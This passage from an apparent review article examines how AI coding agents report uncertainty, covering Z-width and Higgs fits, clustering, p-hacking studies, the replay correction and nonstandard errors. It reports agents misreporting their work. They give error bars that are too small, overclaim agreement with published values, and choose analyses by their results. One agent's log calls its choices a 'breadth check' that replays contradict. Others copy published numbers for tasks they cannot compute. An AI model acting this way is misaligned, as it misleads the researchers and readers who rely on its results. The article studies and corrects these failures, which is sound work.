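| Strong coupling | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | 0.1064 ± 0.0198 | −0.6 | 22 | 13 |
| Higgs signal strength | 1.01 ± 0.41 | 1.20 ± 1.13 | +0.2 | 2.8 | 0.5 |

The pull for the Z width is −3.4. If all nine results were independent and had accurate uncertainties, the chance of any pull this large would be under 1%. Coverage otherwise looks good, with seven of the nine pulls below 1 in magnitude and eight below 2.

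However, the agents' values for the rate of hadronic decays, the number of neutrino types and the strong coupling are all further from the published values than their Z width is, measured in units of the published uncertainty. Their pulls are small because the agents' own uncertainties are 12 to 22 times the published ones. The agent wrongly claimed much more precision for the Z width.

The agent's value for the strong coupling, which sets the strength of the force that binds quarks together, is 9.8% too low, but its uncertainty is about 17%, so the pull is only −0.6. With an uncertainty of 0.005 instead of 0.0198, the same value would have had a pull of −2.3. The wide interval honestly describes a poor measurement, so the small pull doesn't show that the measurement was good.

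The Higgs result is even less informative. Signal strength is the observed rate of a process divided by the rate that theory predicts, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no Higgs signal. The agent's result of 1.20 ± 1.13 is close to the published 1.01, but its uncertainty is so wide that a result of 0 would have had a pull of only −0.8. The agent nevertheless wrote that its result "lands directly on" the published value.

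The breakdown of this uncertainty is also hard to interpret. The agent attributes 1.10 to systematic effects and only 0.23 to statistics, yet it writes that the amount of data and the use of a single decay channel limit the precision. More data would reduce some of the systematic terms, but it isn't the obvious remedy when systematic effects dominate. Moreno and colleagues estimate that a statistical uncertainty of 0.45 would remain even with a larger dataset and no systematic effects. Statistical uncertainty should not be smaller with less data, so the agent's 0.23 probably comes from splitting the total differently.

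Some of the extra uncertainty in all nine results is unavoidable. Public releases of collider data often contain only part of the original sample and leave out calibrations that the original teams had. An agent that lacks a calibration should report a larger uncertainty.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. The pull is calculated as if the agent's result and the published one were independent, but they can come from some of the same collisions. Shared errors would make the true disagreement larger than the pull indicates. The agents could also find the published values, because blinding hid only the data. Agreement with a published value is therefore weaker evidence than success in a known-truth test, where the agent can't look up the answer.

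### A late correction and a broken test

The Higgs result changed after the agent saw the full data. Its first fit gave a signal strength of 0.34 ± 1.20. In that fit, the agent assigned an arbitrary uncertainty of ±35% to the background from top quarks, although it had measured this background in a separate sample. When it added the measurement to the fit, the background came out 35% below the simulation, with an uncertainty of 12%, and the signal strength rose to 1.20 ± 1.13.

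The agent was right to use the measurement, which was better than an arbitrary range. But it made the change after getting a surprisingly low result, and it might not have looked as hard for a problem if the first fit had given 1.0. The change also moved the answer by 0.86, about three quarters of the final uncertainty.

In the same analysis, a mistake in the agent's goodness-of-fit test made every fit look nearly perfect, with p-values of about 0.99. This test checks whether the model describes the data, and if the model doesn't, the error bar from the fit can't be trusted. When a model is correct, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so getting 0.99 every time is a sign that the test is broken. The agent eventually switched to the standard test, and the p-value for the main fit fell to 0.065, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

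JFC's automatic checks flag fits that are much too poor. Moreno and colleagues list no check for fits that are consistently too good, though one would be easy to add.

A rebuild of the Higgs model in separate software reproduced all the fitted values, which is good evidence that the agent calculated them correctly. But the rebuild used the same list of uncertainties, so it couldn't show whether any were missing.

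### Correlated errors in the Lund plane

In one ALEPH analysis, an agent measured the Lund plane density, a map of how often quarks emit radiation at different angles and momenta. Nobody had published this measurement for electron–positron collisions, so it may be the first. The agent found an average of 4.751 emissions in each half of a collision, with an uncertainty of 0.224. The statistical part of that uncertainty is 0.0014, so reporting only the statistical error would have understated the total by a factor of 160.

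The agent's first draft claimed that the data ruled out several simulation programs "at high significance". The reviewer agents traced this claim to an oversimplified treatment of correlated systematic uncertainties and forced a revision.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the data lie 10% above a simulation in all 57 bins of the map, and each bin has an uncertainty of 6%. If the errors in the bins are independent, averaging reduces the uncertainty to 6%/√57 = 0.8%, and the excess is 12.6 standard deviations. If all the bins share a single error that moves them together, averaging doesn't reduce the uncertainty, and the excess is only 1.7 standard deviations. The agent's measurement was closer to the second case, because one pattern of error, in which every bin moves in the same direction, accounted for 66% of the total variance.

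Using the correlations properly is difficult too. The agent was fitting a factor to scale each simulation to the data. The data were higher than the simulations, so the factor had to be above 1, but a fit with the full table of correlations gave values between 0.32 and 0.68. Physicists call this problem Peelle's Pertinent Puzzle. Suppose two measurements of the same quantity give 1.5 and 1.0, each with an independent error of 10% and a shared error of 20%. The standard formula for combining them gives 0.88, which is below both. This happens because a percentage error is smaller in absolute terms for the lower value, so the formula treats lower values as more precise.

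The agent recognised and reported the puzzle. It then ignored the correlations between bins, added an allowance for uncertainty in the simulations, and did not claim to exclude any of the simulations. The conclusion is suitably cautious, but the p-values assume that the bins are independent, and the agent's own analysis shows that they aren't.

Some overstatement also remained after the review. The final report says that the data exceed the simulations by 9–18%, and argues that this excess is genuine partly because it is well above the largest single uncertainty component, 3.0%. The excess should instead be compared with the total uncertainty, which is 4.7% for the average number of emissions. The smallest excess is then less than two standard deviations, although the largest is still more than three.

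### Diagnosis without repair

Moreno and colleagues describe "correct diagnosis but deferred treatment" as the most characteristic feature of the agents' work. The agents wrote thorough first drafts in which they identified problems with their own work, but they often didn't go back and fix them. For example, the agent didn't fix the problem with the top-quark background even though it had already made the measurement it needed.

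The error in the Z width is more serious because it remained in the final result. The agent explained in its report why its value was too low. Its selection caught a different share of the collisions away from the peak energy than at the peak, and it didn't fully correct for this. The width depends mainly on how the collision rate away from the peak compares with the rate at the peak, so the remaining error affected it directly. Although the agent knew about the problem, its stated uncertainty of 0.0124 GeV was far too small for an offset of 0.044 GeV.

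Despite the disclosure, someone who uses only the number and its error bar will be misled. If correcting the bias would have taken too long, the agent could at least have estimated its size and included that in the error budget. Some of the unfinished repairs would have required a separate study about as large as the original analysis, and JFC had no way to make the agents do one.

### Measurements under closer supervision

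Physicists have also used agents with much closer oversight. Badea, Maggi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI*, used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to measure thrust in ALEPH data. Thrust describes how closely the particles from a collision line up along one axis. The agents wrote all the code, but a physicist had to approve each major decision, including how to combine the systematic uncertainties.

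The resulting error budget includes much more than the errors that the software reports. Its largest component, over most of the range, comes from replacing the simulation's description of the collisions with three alternatives and taking the largest shift. The budget also includes an uncertainty that would have been easy to miss, from the limited size of the simulated sample used to correct for the detector's imperfections. That sample is smaller than the real one, but the standard software option accounts only for the limited amount of real data. The team therefore estimated the effect of the limited simulation separately, by repeating the correction 200 times with randomly reweighted events. This uncertainty was larger than the statistical uncertainty of the data in every bin.

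Badea and colleagues also left out a large variation, but in a very different way from Claude in Schwartz's project. Earlier ALEPH analyses had estimated one uncertainty by removing electrically neutral particles and measuring the change in the result. Badea and colleagues argue that this measures a different quantity, and so gives an unphysically large uncertainty. They instead vary the detector's response to neutral particles, and show the result without those particles as a separate check. The paper includes both their reasons and the comparison, so a critic can challenge the choice.

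Even with this supervision, the written account of the budget is inconsistent. The text describes the total as a combination of seven components, but the formula omits one of them, the uncertainty from the limited simulation, so it is unclear whether the totals include it. The formula for correlations would also give every systematic component the same correlation pattern between bins as the statistical one, while the results section describes clear differences. Badea and colleagues mention that keeping the code, outputs and text in step as the agents changed them took constant effort, which may explain the inconsistencies.

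In *AI-Assisted Analysis of CMS Open Data*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) supervised Codex as it measured the production of a particle called the J/ψ. Codex ran on the newer models GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In proton collisions, the ratio of Codex's results to the published ones averaged 1.000 across 39 bins, with a typical scatter of 0.215.

According to Cui and colleagues, an unguided agent can make three mistakes with uncertainties:

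- It treats several particle candidates from the same simulated collision as independent, which makes the uncertainty too small.
- It adds up the squares of related model variations as if they were separate effects. This can make the uncertainty too large: four alternative versions of one ingredient that each shift the result by 3% would give 6%.
- It silently assigns zero uncertainty to effects for which it has no calibration.

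The team introduced a rule against each mistake. Agents had to group candidates by the collision they came from, use the largest shift among alternatives for the same ingredient, and name every effect they couldn't evaluate. Cui and colleagues don't say how often agents made these mistakes without the rules. They collected 64 examples of errors of all kinds from the agent's sessions, but this was not a complete count.

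In one of the fits to lead–lead collisions, a background term shrank to zero. This left another parameter undetermined, and the software reported an artificially small uncertainty. An automatic check caught the problem. The agent then removed the term, recalculated the uncertainty, and got 256.0 events with an uncertainty of about 18. The estimate had changed by less than 0.01, so comparing it with the published value would not have revealed the faulty error bar.

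### Standard errors when observations are not independent

Treating related observations as independent is just as easy outside physics. Patients attend the same hospital, pupils share a teacher, and one person may answer several questions. Statisticians call such groups clusters. If each cluster contains m observations, and any two observations in the same cluster have a correlation of ρ, the correct standard error of an average is

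SE = SE₀ × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where SE₀ is the standard error that assumes independence.

In the earlier example, an agent averaged 100 readings and got a standard error of 0.2. Suppose it took ten readings on each of ten days, and readings from the same day had a correlation of 0.5. The correct standard error is then 0.2 × √5.5 = 0.47, the same as for about 18 independent readings. A "95%" interval based on 0.2 would cover the true average only about 60% of the time, even with no calibration or model error. Taking more readings on the same ten days would barely help, because each day's readings would still share an error.

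There is some direct evidence that agents overlook clustering. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), a study from University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital, Claude Sonnet 4.6 analysed the treatment outcomes of 7,802 eyes. The agent used Cox models, which estimate how different factors affect the time until an event such as a decline in vision. The outcomes of a patient's two eyes are likely to be related, but the agent did not account for this in its models. It also never tested the Cox models' assumptions, which several variables violated.

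The human researchers' original code also left out the clustering. The agent had not seen this code, so it either made the same omission independently or followed common practice. The effect on the error bars was probably modest, because a cluster contains at most two eyes, and by the formula the correct standard error is then at most √2 ≈ 1.4 times the uncorrected one. Some runs had larger problems that no standard error would show. In several, the agent included a variable despite instructions to exclude it, which in one case reduced a key hazard ratio from 1.43 to 1.22.

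When the researchers later told the agent to run diagnostics and fix any violations, it ran the checks in 17 of 18 cases. So the agent could generally do the tests but didn't do them without being told. This was one agent and one dataset, but the result fits that of Cui and colleagues, who got better uncertainties by adding explicit rules. A standing instruction to identify the independent units before calculating any standard error would be easy to add.

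Clusters can be much larger when the data come from language models, because researchers can easily ask a model the same question many times. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), researchers generated 28,800 simulated psychiatric patients, 30 for each combination of model, demographic group and test condition. They calculate that treating the patients as independent would make the standard errors four to seven times too small. If the 30 answers in a group were identical, the standard errors would be too small by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which compares people and models, uses a similar correction. It groups human ratings by respondent, because most people rated eight descriptions, and model ratings by description, because the researchers sampled 200 answers to each. Both studies show how human researchers handled repeated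 measurements, but neither tests whether an agent would do the same.

Evidence on survey weights is also incomplete. Large surveys give each respondent a weight, so that underrepresented groups count for more. Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026), in *Trusting your LLM*, tested models on 35 tasks with data from the American Community Survey, including weighted population estimates. When the models could run code, their accuracy on descriptive tasks ranged from 75% to 92%. These scores are for the estimates, and the article gives no results for standard errors.

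An agent that uses only this survey's main weights will produce the correct weighted estimate but an unreliable standard error. The Census Bureau supplies 80 additional sets of weights, and an analyst gets the standard error by repeating the calculation with each set and measuring how much the answer varies. The agent has to learn from the documentation that these weights exist, and Dotter and Shao (2026), in *Trusting your LLM*, found that clear documentation of the data was critical to getting reliable results. This skill would be easy to test, because the additional weights give a definite standard error to compare with the agent's.

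## Choosing the analysis after seeing the result

Selective reporting can make an interval false even when the error budget behind it is complete and correct.

### How selection makes a correct p-value false

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect. When there is no effect and the analyst chose the analysis in advance, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it falls below 0.05 in 5% of studies.

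Suppose an agent tests whether a training programme changed six unrelated outcomes, and it changed none of them. The p-values are 0.71, 0.03, 0.44, 0.92, 0.18 and 0.56, and the agent reports only the 0.03. It calculated that p-value correctly, and a test of that outcome alone would give 0.03 or less in only 3% of studies. But the smallest of six p-values would be 0.03 or less in 1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 17% of studies, and 0.05 or less in 26%. With twenty outcomes, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%.

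If the agent looks at a table of averages, notices which outcome differs most between the groups, and tests only that one, the false-positive rate is about the same as if it had run all six tests, but the record shows only one test.

Choosing the outcome this way also makes confidence intervals miss the true effect more often than they should. A 95% interval normally excludes zero exactly when the p-value is below 0.05. The true effect here is zero, so if the agent always reports the outcome with the smallest of the six p-values, its "95%" intervals contain the true effect only 74% of the time. If it reports only significant results, none of its intervals contain the true effect.

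When an effect is real but small, selection also exaggerates it. Suppose the true effect equals one standard error, and the agent reports it only when it is significant. The reported estimates average about 2.5 times the true effect, and the intervals contain the true effect 84% of the time. Wider intervals would restore the coverage, but the estimates would still be too large.

### Compelling findings in data with no effects

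Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often current agents report false findings of this kind. They simulated 100 datasets from a randomised trial of an invented employment programme with 2,000 participants. Each dataset had nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and psychological distress, at 6 and 12 months after the programme. The programme had no effect on any of them.

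The agent was prompted for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. It also had to explain its choice and discuss the finding's exploratory nature. A codebook fixed the basic statistical method, but the agent could choose the outcome, the follow-up, the group of participants and the control variables.

| Agent | Runs that led with p ≤ 0.05 | Coverage of "95%" intervals | Tests the agent said it ran (median) | Significant reports with a correction for multiple tests | Significant reports with the corrected p-value in the opening |
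|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 46% | 378 | 96% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 26% | 342 | 100% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 12% | 312 | 100% | 25% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 2% | 90 | 58% | 7% |

The coverage column follows from the previous column because every true effect is zero. Even for the most restrained agent, more than half of the intervals missed the true value.

The analyses were sound, and the false findings came from choosing which program to report. On new datasets with no effects, GPT-6-Luna's programs gave significant results between 4.1% and 5.9% of the time, as a 5% test should.

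Asking for a compelling finding encourages agents to search for one, and they were often open about doing so. Opus 5.5 opened 54% of its reports of a significant finding by saying that the finding fails in some way, for example after a correction for multiple tests, and Sonnet 5.5 did so in 65% of its reports. But Sol gave no concrete reason to doubt the result in 70% of its openings, and Luna gave none in 85%.

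Gunsilius and colleagues also used data from three published studies, in case simulated data provoked unusual behaviour. The studies covered a workplace wellness programme, financial information for mothers, and ethical shopping. They assigned the treatment labels at random, which made the true effects zero but kept the rest of the data realistic. Luna reported a significant finding in 97% of 102 runs.

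### The replay correction

You can restart an agent with no memory of its first attempt, which you can't do with a human analyst. Gunsilius and colleagues use such restarts to measure how much an agent's choice of analysis depends on the result, and then adjust the p-value for that dependence.

Let u be the p-value that the agent reports. The reader needs to know how often a p-value this small would occur among datasets where the agent chooses this analysis. Bayes' rule gives

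P(p ≤ u | chosen) = P(p ≤ u) × P(chosen | p ≤ u) / P(chosen)

If there is no effect, P(p ≤ u) is just u. The corrected p-value is therefore u × λ, where

λ = P(chosen | p ≤ u) / P(chosen)

The ratio λ is how often the agent chooses the analysis when the result looks at least this favourable, divided by how often it chooses the analysis overall. If the choice doesn't depend on the result, λ is 1 and the p-value needs no correction. If the agent chooses the analysis only when p is at most u, λ is 1/u and the corrected p-value is 1, so the result is no evidence.

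Suppose an agent reports p = 0.03. The correction then works as follows.

1. Save the program that produced the result.
2. Draw random subsamples of the data, for example a tenth of the participants at a time, and run the saved program on each. Put the subsamples with p ≤ 0.03 in a "favourable" group and the rest in an "unfavourable" group.
3. Restart the agent with the original prompt on 200 subsamples from each group, and let it choose its own analysis every time.
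4. Count how often it chooses the original analysis, meaning the same statistical model, population, outcome and null hypothesis. Suppose it does so in 48 of the favourable subsamples (24%) and 19 of the unfavourable ones (9.5%).
5. Work out the overall rate. If there is no effect, 3% of datasets are favourable, so the rate is 0.03 × 24% + 0.97 × 9.5% = 9.9%. The ratio λ is 24/9.9 = 2.4.
6. Multiply. The corrected p-value is 0.03 × 2.4 = 0.072, which is no longer below 0.05.

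The subsamples have to look like real datasets, because agents inspect the files they receive. Resampling with replacement, a common statistical method, would leave duplicate rows that an agent could notice. In early experiments, agents noticed that the sample size in the codebook didn't match the data and spent part of the analysis trying to explain why, so the researchers adjusted the codebook for every subsample.

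In one check of the method, the researchers gave Luna exact rules for choosing among 108 regressions on immigration and support for welfare. Under three different rules, Luna reported the same regression from the full dataset, with the same p-value.

| Rule for choosing | Reported p | λ | Corrected p | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always report this regression | 0.026 | 1.00 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
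| Report the most negative result | 0.026 | 1.38 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Report this regression if it is negative and significant, otherwise the most negative alternative | 0.026 | 14.3 | 0.366 | 0.350 |

A reader who saw only the estimate and its p-value could not tell these cases apart, although the evidence is strong in one and almost worthless in another.

When Luna chose freely, the correction reduced the share of false findings from 98% to 5.1% on the simulated trials and from 97% to 5.9% on the published data with random treatment labels. The typical λ was 19 and 15 respectively. Part of this reduction came from missing answers. For 19 of the 99 usable simulated trials, the original analysis was not chosen in any replay, so there was no ratio to calculate, and the method counts such results as not significant. The corrections were also imprecise. Even with 640 replays per analysis, the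 95% interval for the corrected p-value was 0.71 wide on average.

### What the correction assumes and costs

The correction deals only with selection. It assumes that the p-value would have been right if the agent had fixed the analysis in advance, so it doesn't correct for a missing error term or an ignored cluster of patients. It also relies on the agent to describe its analysis truthfully and to recognise when two descriptions match. For weaker models, Gunsilius and colleagues recommend having a stronger model check the matches.

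The user must choose the prompt without looking at the data and must not intervene after that. If the user reads an early result and asks for another attempt, the user's choices become part of the selection and can't be replayed. The data must consist of independent units, such as people or whole clusters, which excludes time series and most spatial data. The agent must also choose the reported analysis reasonably often, but an open request such as "find me something interesting" could produce a different analysis each time.

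The hardest assumption to check is that selection is at least as strong on small subsamples as on the full data. A modest effect elsewhere in the data might influence the agent's choice with 2,000 participants but be too small to distinguish from noise with 200. The estimated λ could then be too small, and more replays would make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

Replaying an agent also takes a lot of time. For one dataset, Gunsilius and colleagues ran 3,000 replays to correct a single p-value. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose its analysis as the computer took to run it. The researchers therefore sort the subsamples with the fast program before starting any agents, and use a small pilot to decide how many replays each group needs. The pilot reduced the number of replays needed by a factor of three to five.

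The method also gives a corrected p-value but no corrected confidence interval. In principle, you could build one by testing every possible effect size and keeping those the corrected test doesn't reject, but this would take more computation, and Gunsilius and colleagues mention it only as a possibility.

An older practice is to split the data. The agent explores one half, and someone runs its chosen analysis once on the other half. When the researchers gave the simulated programme a real effect on employment, a test of employment fixed in advance detected a smaller effect 79% of the time and a larger one 99% of the time. The replay test detected them 49.5% and 88% of the time. By a rough calculation, a test of employment on half the participants would detect them about 50% and 86% of the time.

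Splitting would do somewhat worse than this in practice, because the agent might pick the wrong outcome in the exploratory half. With the smaller effect, Luna chose an outcome with no true effect in 12 of 99 runs even with all the data. But splitting needs one agent run instead of hundreds, and it produces an ordinary confidence interval. Gunsilius and colleagues object that splitting restricts the agent's flexibility, and it also works only if the agent can't see the second half. For a large dataset of independent people, splitting still looks like the better default, while replay is useful when the agent has already seen all the data.

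### Two re-analyses of published data

Gunsilius and colleagues applied the correction to data from David Card and Alan Krueger's classic 1994 minimum-wage study. That study compared employment at 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05. Gunsilius and colleagues prompted Luna to explore several defensible analyses and lead with the most statistically compelling finding.

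Luna reported that the increase added 2.97 full-time-equivalent employees per restaurant, with p = 0.025. A similar regression in the original study gave 2.30, with p = 0.055. In replays on 150 restaurants at a time, Luna chose this analysis in 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others. With λ at 1.72, the corrected p-value is 0.043. Its upper bound, which allows for the limited number of replays, is 0.052, so the finding narrowly fails the replay test. For GPT-6.1-Sol, a stronger model, λ was 1.98, which raised the p-value from 0.027 to 0.053.

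The replays also show where the selection happened. Agents could count employees in several ways and could choose whether to adjust for the restaurant chain. They chose each of these options between 2 and 12.6 times as often when it gave the lowest p-value. Yet two AI reviewers, one checking the other's verdicts, found 99.5% of the analyses methodologically sound. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to find the truth from the willingness to let only the evidence shape the conclusion. A reviewer who checks whether an analysis is defensible tests that ability and can easily miss a lack of that willingness.

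Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no selection on this task. It chose the same analysis in about 90% of replays whether or not the result looked favourable, and it nearly always declined to lead with the most compelling result, even though it had looked at about 30 results on the full dataset. Familiarity with the study may have helped, since the model named Card and Krueger in 19% of its sessions, but its λ was still 1.01 when the researchers disguised the data. The same model reported false findings in 74% of the simulated trials, so good behaviour on one task is weak evidence of good behaviour on another.

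The other re-analysis used survey answers from 154,921 people in 46 countries about what governments should provide. In the prompt, a fictional researcher who worked with groups in favour of more open immigration asked for the most compelling finding on whether immigration erodes support for welfare. Luna ran the same regression for six outcomes, got six negative estimates, and chose support for the unemployed because that estimate was the clearest. An immigrant share 10 percentage points higher was associated with 4.6 points less support on a 100-point scale (p = 0.012).

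Luna had written in its log that the extra regressions were a "breadth check" and not a result-driven decision, but the replays contradict this. Luna chose the analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others, which gives a λ of 2.42 and a corrected p-value of 0.030. Selection weakened the evidence, but the finding remains significant after allowing for the number of replays.

The imaginary client would not have welcomed this finding either. Luna reached the same analysis in 13 of 20 further runs with this prompt, and in 11 of 20 with a version written from the opposite side of the debate. It seems to have selected analyses that gave strong evidence rather than ones that supported the client's opinion, so checking whether an agent's results please the user would not have exposed the problem.

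### Why the agents' own corrections fail

Most of the agents tried to correct for their searches. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. The Holm correction is slightly less strict but treats the smallest p-value in the same way.

These corrections are valid only if someone fixes the list of tests before seeing the data and includes every analysis the agent might have reported on any dataset. Agents count only the tests they ran. In the minimum-wage task, Sol counted 26 and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. In other runs on subsamples, its count ranged from 6 to 194, and in runs on the full data with random state labels, from 12 to 1,252. In at least a quarter of its replays, Sol chose an analysis that wasn't among the original 26.

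The list of 26 analyses was too short to be valid, because a complete list would have to include all 129 that the replays reported. Multiplying the p-value of 0.027 by 26 still raises it to about 0.70, which leaves almost no evidence for the finding, and multiplying by anything above 37 raises it to the maximum of 1. The replay correction raised it only to 0.053.

Even a complete list of analyses would only limit false findings on average across those an agent might report. An analysis the agent would have chosen whatever the result needs little correction, but one it chooses rarely, and almost only when the result is significant, can need a correction factor larger than the number of tests.

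The agents also applied their corrections inconsistently. In 49 simulated trials with a real effect, Sol reported the same correct analysis every time, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and made no correction in the other nine. It kept 30 of the 49 true findings, and would have kept 39 with a correction based on how often it selects this analysis.

Perhaps the most important failure is that agents rarely gave readers the corrected p-value. In the trials with no effects, no agent returned it as its single finding. At most a quarter of the openings gave it, even though Sol and both Claude models had nearly always calculated it, so the failure is closer to one of reporting than of statistics.

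### Requests that agents refuse and requests that they accept

P-hacking is searching for a significant result. In February 2026, Samuel Asher, Andrew Hall and colleagues at Stanford reported in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* that agents mostly refused direct requests for significance, but searched through specifications when a prompt presented the search as a legitimate part of the analysis. A test of refusals therefore measures whether an agent recognises a request to p-hack, not whether it will p-hack when the request is described differently. The prompts in the simulated trials didn't ask for significance at all.

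The same weakness has appeared in the workplace. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents used in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. Experimenters wanted positive results, and in a number of sessions the agent recommended techniques such as removing the readings from unfavourable days. Searching for a favourable result this way used to take an analyst hours, but an agent can try another comparison with almost no extra work. The team now audits finished sessions for late exclusions, searches across metrics or time windows, and experiments that someone extended after seeing the results.

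An agent can also choose a number because it matches an answer it already knows. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data and code from 54 papers and asked them to reproduce particular results. Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because some of the material was missing. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex both recognised all ten as impossible in every run.

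When the researchers also supplied the published paper, overall accuracy rose slightly, from 93.4% to 94.5% for Claude Code and from 62.1% to 65.4% for Codex. But accuracy on the impossible tasks fell to 63.3% and 90%, respectively, because the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of saying they couldn't calculate it. Prompts that prioritized matching the published results over running the supplied code could also lead the agents to search for analyses that produced those results.

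Ten tasks are too few for precise rates, and both models are now old. Still, a number copied from the paper is worse than one from a biased analysis, because it matches the published result exactly without adding any evidence. Any error bar given with it describes someone else's calculation.

Sometimes an agent changes the standard for judging an estimate rather than the estimate itself. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), agents tested whether immigration reduces support for social policy. One version of the prompt told them to select the defensible approach whose result was closest to the hypothesis. The estimates barely changed, but Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20 with the ordinary prompt. Only two of its conclusions quoted a decision rule set in advance, down from ten. The replay correction wouldn't detect this,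 because it adjusts the p-value for the choice of model and hypothesis, and the agent could change its conclusion without changing either.

### How far neutral prompts help

The obvious remedy is to ask a neutral question, which is easy to do and probably helps with some kinds of bias. A researcher who writes the causalinf newsletter gave agents the same minimum-wage task with slightly different hints about the expected effect. In the logs, Claude Code ran a model, looked at the result, and then announced that it would try something else.

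Newer models may be less influenced by hints in the prompt. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents personas for or against immigration, and the agents' estimates tended to match their personas. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6: 22 of 37 agents reported a significant result in their persona's direction. No agents using Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna did. Yet these are two of the models that reported false findings in 74% and 98% of the simulated trials, so a model can resist an opinion in the prompt and still choose its analysis after seeing the result.

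An agent can also search for a significant result when the prompt is neutral. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code a dataset on the behaviour of 100 people and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. The agent checked every pair of variables and reported the strongest significant result, that people with more education had fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019). It disclosed the search but didn't adjust the p-value for it. Among ten unrelated variables, which form 45 pairs, the chance of at least one p-value that small would be about 58%.

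*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) offers counter-evidence from two projects, in which agents began with marketable claims and then dropped them in favour of negative results. Seven of eleven people had expected the agent to p-hack or cherry-pick, but a review of the model's raw outputs and all the code found no significant cases of gaming the evaluation. Two projects are too few to estimate how often open-ended work ends in a false discovery, but they show that it doesn't always do so.

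Gunsilius and colleagues didn't run a neutral version of the simulated trial, so we don't know how much of the 54% to 98% comes from the word "compelling". Running one would be easy and useful. I'd guess the rate would fall a good deal but stay well above 5%, because an agent that has to pick one result from hundreds needs some basis for the choice, and effect size is the obvious one.

Fixing the outcome, the population and the method in the prompt, before the agent sees the data, reliably prevents it from choosing an analysis by its result. Where the prompt leaves a choice open, agents can still disagree even if they ignore their results. The A/B testing team uses a version of this rule. An agent may look anywhere while debugging, but a decision to launch a product should rest on metrics, success criteria and a duration fixed before the experiment began.

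Committing to an analysis in advance is harder when a language model generates or labels the data, because a researcher can keep changing the model or the prompt until the result is significant. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes preregistering the analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet, so that nobody can try out different versions of the analysis on it first.

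Fixing the whole analysis in advance gives up much of what makes agents attractive to researchers, which is their ability to explore data quickly and find things nobody thought to ask about. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists and found that 20% had adopted coding agents in their work. Researchers can keep the exploration if they use its p-values only to rank ideas, then test the chosen idea on data the agent hasn't seen.

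## Different agents, different answers from the same data

Even if an agent commits to an analysis before seeing any results, a competent analyst could defend many others, and another agent might have chosen one of them. The error bar in the agent's report doesn't account for this, because a standard error describes only how much the estimate would vary if someone repeated the same analysis on many new samples.

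### The nonstandard error

Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues coined the term "nonstandard error" for the spread of results among analysts who get the same data and question but make different choices. In their study, *Nonstandard Errors* (2024), 164 teams of researchers tested the same six hypotheses about a financial market on the same data. Researchers usually measure the nonstandard error by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates. Among these human teams, it was about as large as the standard error of a single estimate, and the teams underestimated it.

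In the running example, suppose the agent's standard error of 0.36 covers only statistical and calibration uncertainty. Four more agents analyse the same data, each also reporting a standard error of 0.36, and the five estimates are 9.0, 9.6, 10.0, 10.4 and 11.0. The standard deviation of these estimates is 0.76, about twice the standard error each agent reported.

An estimate from one randomly chosen agent varies for both reasons. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* separates them with the law of total variance:

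total variance = (average variance from new data, with the analysis fixed) + (variance between the analyses' long-run average estimates)

In the example, the combined uncertainty is √(0.36² + 0.76²) = 0.84, and the 95% interval widens from ±0.71 to ±1.65. If 0.84 is correct, the original interval contains the true value only about 60% of the time.

The sum makes sense only if the agents all estimate the same quantity, are a fair sample of the defensible analyses, and make errors that average out to zero. Five agents that all omit the same correction will agree closely and all be wrong. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets similar conditions for adding up variances when language models label or score data. It treats the choice of model as a fixed effect, which analysts should report beside the estimate unless they have averaged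 over several models.

Adding the spread between agents' estimates can also count the same uncertainty twice. If each agent's error bar already includes the 0.6 for model uncertainty from the original budget, much of the spread is already covered. Some overlap remains even with error bars of 0.36, because agents that exclude different readings will get slightly different estimates by chance, and the standard error already accounts for that variation.

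Averaging the five estimates would reduce the 0.76 only if the analyses differ by something like random error. If one analysis is right and nobody knows which, the average mixes its estimate with wrong ones, and adding more agents won't make the average more accurate.

### What 150 agents found in the same market data

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, repeated the human experiment with 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6. The data were ten years of trades and price quotes for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Each agent had to choose how to measure six features of the market, say whether each had changed, and report its yearly change with a standard error. The agents worked in isolation because, in trial runs without it, they had found and copied each other's outputs.

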